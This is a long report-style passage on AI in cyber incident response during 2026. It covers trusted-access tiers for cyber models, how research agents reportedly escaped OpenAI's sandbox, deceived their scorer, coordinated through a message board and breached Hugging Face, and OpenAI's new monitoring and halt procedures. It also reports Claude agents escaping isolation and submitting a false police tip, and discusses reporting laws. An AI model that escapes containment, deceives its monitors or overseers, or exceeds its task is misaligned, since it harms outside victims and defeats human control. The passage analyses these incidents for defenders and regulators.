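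3. Save the best model's files and install them on machines that have no route to the internet and that production accounts can't reach.
4. Have someone other than the installer start the model from written instructions, and time a full analysis.
5. Repeat the test when better models appear, and keep the old one until its replacement passes.

The second step is necessary because open-weight models can also refuse requests. The reason for the third is that many organisations would otherwise download the model from Hugging Face during the emergency, and Hugging Face could be the company under attack.

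The fourth step shows whether the machines are fast enough. Suppose a log has 17,000 events of 300 tokens (short pieces of text) each, or 5.1 million tokens in total. A system that reads 1,000 tokens a second needs 85 minutes to read the log once, and a system ten times slower needs more than 14 hours. Investigators will usually want several passes, such as one for the timeline and another for exposed credentials.

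A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small company could do this without a rack of expensive processors. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers. A smaller model may be enough for a smaller log, and the test in the second step would show whether it is. Renting a machine is cheaper than buying one, but it puts the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, on someone else's hardware.

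### Trusted access and other ways round the refusals

Developers have their own remedies, most of which relax the safeguards for people they have checked.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | General models without the outer filters on cyber requests |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved teams doing advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or authorised test attacks | Models trained for cyber work, which refuse less |
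| Daybreak partners (OpenAI) | Customers of an approved security firm | The firm uses the models for them |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Defensive practitioners | General models for work that attackers might also do |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, as of June 2026 | Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time |
| Rerouting on Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Everyone | A weaker model answers some requests |

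OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the Blue tier for most defenders, including incident responders. Applicants for either tier verify their identity, accept monitoring and declare that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key. By early September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It subsidises access for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments, small banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

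A company that doesn't want its own access can hire one of the partners. The partner can't transfer its access to the customer, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), so the customer should sign the contract before it needs help.

OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

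| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes the outer filters but leaves the refusals trained into the model. That may be fine for a responder, who wants to understand an exploit and doesn't need to build one. These figures don't show how often Blue refuses to read attack logs, so a team should test it on logs from a past incident.

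Newer models have come with tighter conditions. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI had also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

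Anthropic has relied more on restricting whole models. It limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners, and in June 2026 it released Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Earlier that year, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, recorded the switch in the request logs and let users report mistakes.

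Rerouting a request to another model is less disruptive than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. But the answer may be worse, and a responder who misses the rerouting notice could rely on a timeline from a model the team never tested. Responders should therefore record which model produced each finding.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is only weak evidence that the restrictions work, because few people had access to Mythos, Fable had been public for only a short time, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

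### Losing access

Around 19 August 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum began reporting that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished without notice. Some had held it for a day, others for more than a month. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI attributes the loss to a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and asks them to verify their identity again. Several people then failed the new check. One reported that the system blocked further attempts after the third failure. Another wrote that support staff had confirmed the fault but could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

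Nothing in the thread suggests that OpenAI meant to exclude these researchers. Their strongest complaint was that they had lost their approval through the company's own fault, and that it then treated them as new applicants with no effective appeal. The thread doesn't show how many people lost access or how many got it back. A team whose only approved account failed during an incident would be in the same position as Hugging Face in July. Teams should therefore have at least two approved people, check their access every month and keep the local model as well.

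Governments can also cut off access. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their release to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders two weeks later. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

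In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some users feared that they would be training a competitor. Johnson quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, as saying that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent misuse. Even if that is right, OpenAI may use what a responder submits, so credentials and customers' records should stay out of personal accounts.

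### Attackers with open-weight models

None of these controls affects an attacker who runs an open-weight model. The attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no developer sees the requests or can warn the victim. When OpenAI launched trusted access in February, it wrote that many cyber-capable models, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available.

Attackers might also use a hosted model for difficult work that looks innocent, such as explaining a piece of code, and an open-weight model for the openly malicious steps. The hosted model's developer would then see very little to investigate, even if it reviewed the whole account.

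Safeguards on hosted models still hinder attackers. Criminals probably would not work so hard to steal API keys if open-weight models served them equally well, although a stolen key also lets them avoid paying for computing.

How strict a safeguard should be depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued against the June restrictions on these grounds in Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He says an analysis of Fable 5 showed no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. The same reasoning applies to refusing to analyse attack logs. GLM-5.2 could analyse them, so the refusals delayed Hugging Face but would barely have hindered an attacker. The case for restricting a model that can break into well-protected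 systems is much stronger, but only until an open-weight model can do the same.

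## When a developer's own agent is the attacker: stopping it and telling those affected

In July, Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own systems. OpenAI could switch them off, but it didn't know until 20 July that the agents were its own.

### Why ordinary incident response fits badly

Most response plans assume that the intruder comes from outside. NIST, NSA and CISA define a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a computer system, and a control incident as one that originates from an AI system. The July attack was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, and it was both for OpenAI because its agents also broke into its own research systems.

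The warning signs are different too. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines with permission and held credentials OpenAI had given them. Their task was to hack something, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that existing response frameworks don't deal adequately with systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose behaviour nobody can control. Responders who can't tell how far a problem with such a system extends may shut down far more than necessary.

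Developers had some notice of the gap, because *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency protocols a year before the intrusion. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes updating NIST's general incident response guidelines and clarifying which duties fall to developers, deployers and users.

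### OpenAI's decisions, from the first alert to the last shutdown

The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's August report.

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were searching the research network for open connections | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Someone had created an unauthorised administrator account on the package store and added scripts that could run commands | Took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
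| 7 July | – | Resumed hacking tests with a rebuilt store |
| 19 July | Unusual requests from accounts linked to the store | Investigated, then stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the sandboxes' outbound access |
| 23 July | – | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked the model files |
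| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Another version of the model, with little traffic | Shut it down |

By 27 June, the responders knew that agents taking ExploitGym were using the store both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Around 26 May, another internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

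OpenAI's decision to resume tests on 7 July looks worse in hindsight than the one on 27 June, because by July it had found an administrator-level compromise. It closed the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's manufacturer. That is a sensible response to a human intruder, who can't be switched off, but OpenAI could have switched these agents off. Instead, it gave the same tests to agents with the same tendencies, and at 00:06 on 8 July they reached the internet by another route.

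OpenAI sometimes withdrew a model because of its behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face.

Switching the agents off also took days. The order to stop all use of the model came six days after the alert on 19 July, and the last known version ran for another four. Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 message-board folders and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The agents had also created public entry points, which would have stayed open even with every model switched off and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure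 to the internet.

### The procedure OpenAI has adopted since

OpenAI's reforms amount to a six-step procedure. In August, the first three steps were in use, though OpenAI was still extending the monitoring to more work. The other three were under development.

1. A monitor reads the agents' reasoning and actions and flags signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get round security.
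2. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.
3. The people paged may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers within a short time, software ends the test.
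5. Staff can halt every test of a given kind across the company, choosing by workload, agent or task.
6. People with defined authority decide whether to isolate systems, tell affected parties and restart.

A severity scale will determine the response to each behaviour. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that should count are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security. Its agents had done the first two by 27 June.

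The most valuable change is in the third step, where on-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This is the right default because a mistaken pause usually does far less harm than an attack on another company. Under this rule, a pause on 27 June would have come 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

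However, the rule has a loophole. In June, responders confirmed that the activity behind the alert was real but decided that it didn't matter. Staff under pressure to finish a test could do the same by calling an alert "expected behaviour". The severity scale therefore has to list behaviour that requires a pause even when staff think they understand it.

Thirty minutes to notify people and thirty to decide also add up to an hour, during which the agents would have taken about 320 more actions at the pace Hugging Face recorded on 11 July. Responding within an hour would still have been fast enough to help, because the agents needed about eight hours to get from their first command on a worker to administrator access.

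### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the monitors read agents' reasoning, and these agents reasoned explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer. The ones that joined the attack also recognised that it was unethical. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitors mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on research tests.

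As worded, the claim doesn't show that monitoring would have kept the agents inside OpenAI or protected their first outside victim. The breach began at 04:38 on 11 July. A page exactly one day earlier would have arrived more than two days after the agents reached the internet, and 20 hours after they first ran commands in the Modal customer's application. "More than a day" may, however, mean much earlier.

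The test also used a case whose answer OpenAI already knew. The company studied millions of past runs and says hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen, and would count false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 50,000 runs a day and wrongly pages someone for one in 1,000. Staff would get 50 false pages a day, which would take 25 hours to review at half an hour each. At one in 10,000, they would get five, which they could probably handle.

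The monitoring also takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as cautioning that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A model that left its plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, so the monitor also has to check what agents do, as OpenAI's does.

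And a page only helps if someone acts on it. Staff received an alert on 27 June too.

### The September escape and the 35-second halt

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required a pause. Astra played no part in the July attack.

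A real incident tested the new defences on 20 September. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI pauses frontier model training again* (2026), an agent with an information-retrieval task failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

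This is better evidence that the monitoring works than OpenAI's claim about July, because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. But it reflects worse on the sandbox. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI had made since the Hugging Face incident proved insufficient. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected probing of government websites.

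OpenAI responded more cautiously than it had on 7 July. It blocked the route at two independent layers and abandoned the training run, even though the training had already penalised this kind of escape. It planned to start a new run with more measures to keep the model within its task. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

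In the same November document, OpenAI reports that frontier training runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At July's pace, the agents would take about three actions in that time, compared with nearly 100 in the 18 minutes before September's alert reached a person. Making the halt faster would gain little, because most of the remaining delay is in noticing the problem and deciding to give the order.

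Stopping the model's output also doesn't undo what the agents have already done. If OpenAI had stopped every agent at noon on 12 July, the keys the agents had already posted outside the company would still have worked until Hugging Face cancelled them. The team therefore has to start cleaning up and warning those affected at the same time as it orders the halt.

### Similar incidents at other developers

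Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have attacked outsiders. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had escaped. The outside partner running the tests had set up the network isolation wrongly. The models scanned public internet addresses, got into real servers and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

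Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. That rate is low, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test in July. The rate also depends heavily on the mistake in the network, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a properly closed sandbox.

Afterwards, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. But in August it argued that it did not need to pause as OpenAI had, because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

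On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, from Fortune (October 2026), and a report in The Business Times the same month describe the aftermath. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". When Anthropic defended its safeguards in August, the police did not yet know where the tip came from.

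The agent exploited no vulnerability, so a monitor that looks only for hacking would probably have missed the incident. It still meets the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which includes unauthorised communication with outsiders. A developer therefore has to record every form its agents submit and every message they send, as well as the commands they run. The harm can also be greater than the developer assumes. A detective who took the tip seriously might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person.

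Meta has also disclosed that its models, like Anthropic's, accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constellation Research reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to carry out attacks. These attempts may not have succeeded, and whether 19 is a high rate depends on how many runs the institute examined. Still, the findings cover models from three companies and come partly from a government body, so it is hard to attribute the problem to one company's carelessness.

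### The ten US practices, tested against July

The table sets each of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA beside what happened at OpenAI.

| Stage | Practice | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A shared package store gave isolated agents a way out |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | In June, staff had found the message board, but the responsible leaders did not know about it |
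| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Network alerts worked, but the monitoring of agents' reasoning did not yet cover such tests |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Agents tried to fool the scorer, and OpenAI saw no effect on its monitors' logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | OpenAI preserved the store's storage on 5 July |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The last version of the model stopped ten days after the alert |
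| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July and agents were online just after midnight |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Hugging Face, the victim, had told law enforcement by 16 July |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI made an announcement on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August |

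The seventh practice might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI strengthened its containment before resuming, but it had not verified that the rebuilt store would withstand attacks by the agents. Having another agent spend a day attacking the store from inside a sealed copy might have exposed the remaining flaw.

The agencies make ten recommendations under the first practice. They ask developers to give agents only the access a task needs, to use machines once and then discard them, and to restrict communication between agents to the intended channels. Agents' instructions should state the limits of the task, and any network access agents need should go through a monitored gateway, to approved addresses only. Developers should also work out how an agent might keep a foothold or copy the model's files, and write down in advance how software will respond to particular events.

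The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They want both people and AI systems to test the controls before use, but would allow AI testers only where an agent that exceeded its task could not harm critical systems. This limit makes sense because an agent testing a sandbox may also escape it.

For the second practice, they recommend scoring incidents and near-misses by severity, rehearsing responses, working with independent auditors, and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's package store. If someone had recognised the name and had such a channel to report it, OpenAI might have learned the truth before 20 July.

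Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Seven of the ten do focus on the developer's own systems and staff, and only the eighth is specifically about the people affected. That focus is to be expected in a guide for developers, and the reporting channel also helps victims. The more serious weakness is that the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on any of them.

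### Telling those affected

The July attack affected several parties besides Hugging Face, and each needed different information. The second column is based on OpenAI's report, and the third gives the obvious response.

| Who | What the agents had done | What they needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Taken keys, code and data | Replace the keys and check for changes |
| Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | Acted under their names | Replace the credentials and check their accounts |
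| Modal's customer | Run commands in its application | Require a login and rebuild the application |
| The owner of an outside storage account | Kept attack files and stolen keys there | Replace the credential and preserve the files before deleting them |
| JFrog | Exploited unknown flaws in its product | Fix them and alert other customers |

A developer has to contact victims first, because they may not know they were attacked. Two companies had not noticed Claude's intrusions and might never have looked for them if Anthropic had not warned them.

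The developer should send the first warning before it is certain that its agent is responsible. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible through its warning to Hugging Face on 20 July. If it had finished its own investigation first, each company would have kept working with only part of the evidence.

A useful first notice might read: "Our AI agents appear to have used these four keys on your systems between 9 and 13 July. We have stopped the agents. We don't yet know what they copied. Please cancel the keys and keep your logs." It should also name a person who will answer the phone at night. The keys themselves should go through a secure channel, because emailing working credentials would expose them again. Later notices can list the files copied and the addresses the agents used, and correct earlier statements.

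The public account is less urgent, and some details should wait. OpenAI reported the first store flaw to JFrog privately on 6 July. Publishing it immediately would have shown attackers how to get into other companies' stores before JFrog had a fix.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws require developers to inform governments, but not the companies their agents attack. The table also includes data-protection duties that victims may have.

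| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" after a serious incident |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
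| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Data-protection authority | 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
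| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours |

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

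A federal rule will add reporting duties for US critical infrastructure, though it is aimed at the victims of attacks and not at AI developers as such. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the planned deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the rule was still pending on 28 September.

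The definitions exclude many incidents from these deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has reported about July comes close to meeting either definition. The incident might still count as a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls. That category applies only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that it applies because OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scorer, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test falls well short of a catastrophe.

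The EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the July incident much better. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so it had until 25 July if the code's five-day limit applied. California's 15-day limit would have run until 4 August.

Both reporting periods start only when the developer learns of the incident. A company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time, while one with better monitoring faces an earlier deadline. Regulators could correct this by also asking when the first alert fired and who saw it. For the July incident, the answer would include the alert on 27 June.

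### The EU investigations and the research exemption

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

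Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to report serious incidents took effect a year earlier, but the intrusion into Hugging Face happened three weeks before the Commission gained these powers, so OpenAI may dispute whether the powers apply to that incident.

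Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The research model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, so the exemption seems to apply to it.

Under the same article, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents were acting in the real world by 9 July, but an accidental escape from a sandbox is hard to describe as such a trial. The article also requires excluded research to comply with other EU law, so a developer could still face claims or charges under data-protection or computer-crime rules.

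The exemption is weaker for models already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, and if OpenAI was selling it in the EU by then, the company can't easily claim it hadn't yet reached the market. OpenAI could answer that the test versions were research because they ran without the safeguards that customers get. That would be an awkward argument, because it would let a developer exempt a product from the law by removing its safeguards.

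OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU laws, takes a middle position. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might circumvent oversight, as the July agents did. The Commission would have the strongest case if it started with models already on sale and with what each company did once it knew what had happened. The false police tip shows a limit of this approach. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so the exemption hardly helps Anthropic there, but a tip that the police marked as spam would probably not count as a serious incident.

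## Whether guidance can keep pace with attack tools

In April 2026, Anthropic advised organisations to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. By 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted them to patch in hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Both recommended fast patching, but Anthropic's 24-hour target was out of date in under eight months.

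Guidance keeps pace only if developers revise it, and organisations carry it out, before attack tools overtake it. There is plenty of evidence about the tools, some about the revisions and very little about how organisations carry out the guidance, which is probably the slowest step.

### How fast attack tools improve

AISI tests agents on tasks that need a single skill, such as exploiting one program, and on harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI reported that no model could complete the expert-level single-skill tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The table includes a joint US-UK test published by NIST (2026) and the latest results, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

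| Published | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company (32 steps) | Mythos Preview became the first model to finish |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 |
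| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a better-defended company | GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not cut short, and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI had left a weak route into an earlier range, The Last Ones, for agents to find. It then spent five months building a new range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and left no such route in it. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its ranges before.

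*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, an attacker with $10,000 could try about 60 networks like the one tested.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of AISI's test. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result is better evidence about lateral movement than about breaking in from outside. A median of 15 hours would give a real security team time to notice the attack, if it checked its alerts overnight.

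The trend is steep even excluding this result. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Task length would grow nearly threefold a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. At the faster rate, the tasks agents could complete would have roughly tripled in length between Anthropic's April checklist and the Zero Energy result.

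People disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a leap. Epoch AI's June review put it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The same month, Chris Meserole told a US congressional subcommittee that the newest models were on trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), cites an early 2025 forecast that models would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later. Leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. The testimony also describes steady progress in finding unknown flaws, from one in 2024 to batches of 15 and 20 in 2025.

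Both could be right, because Meserole's evidence is about writing software and finding flaws, not exploiting them. The disagreement matters little to a security team, because on either view models will be much stronger a year after the advice is written.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

In its 2026 Threat Hunting Report, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) examined flaws with a public proof of concept, a published demonstration of how to exploit them. Of the exploitation of these flaws that it observed from January to June, 88% took place within 48 hours of the proof's release. This finding is widely repeated as the broader claim that attackers pick up 88% of public exploits within 48 hours.

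Suppose researchers publish proofs for 100 flaws and CrowdStrike sees attackers use 20 of them. The 88% applies only to those 20, so it doesn't help a defender judge the other 80. If CrowdStrike counted attacks rather than flaws, a few frequently exploited flaws could also account for most of the figure. Comparison with earlier years is difficult too, because previous editions covered only intrusions that people carried out by hand and this one added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

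Early activity can be testing rather than a real attack. After a researcher published an exploit for a Linux flaw on 29 April, CrowdStrike found that about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were tests based on the public code. But it also found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the disclosure.

That case exposes a weakness in Anthropic's deadlines. The flaw let someone who could already run commands on a machine gain more privileges. Because it did not give attackers a way in from the internet, Anthropic's rule would at first have allowed days to patch it. The deadline would have become immediate once CISA listed the flaw as exploited, but some attackers would already have used it by then. The allowance of "days" for internal flaws may therefore be as outdated as the 24-hour one.

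CrowdStrike says attackers were already rushing to exploit new flaws before the latest AI models, and it expects those models to shorten the time to exploitation further. So the 48 hours shouldn't be read as a measure of AI's effect.

Companies that install every new release within the hour risk installing ones that attackers have tampered with. In June 2026, a North Korean group slipped a malicious component into at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Another group compromised more than 300 software components in one day. It makes sense to install fixes for dangerous flaws at once but wait a few days before installing routine updates, so that someone has a chance to notice tampering.

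### Attacks in autumn 2026

In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts still hadn't seen a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

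Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise apparently took about two months to become clear, probably because victims notice intrusions late and then take more time to report them. Guidance issued only after this kind of evidence appears will also be late.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers used no new weaknesses. The NCSC said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of access to hosted models contributed to this. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

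This is the best evidence that the old advice still works. The evidence is weaker for new methods, because a victim is less likely to notice an attack unlike any its staff have seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports alone can't establish how many. A single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others could also produce hundreds of reports.

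On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The timing fits the British and Japanese evidence.

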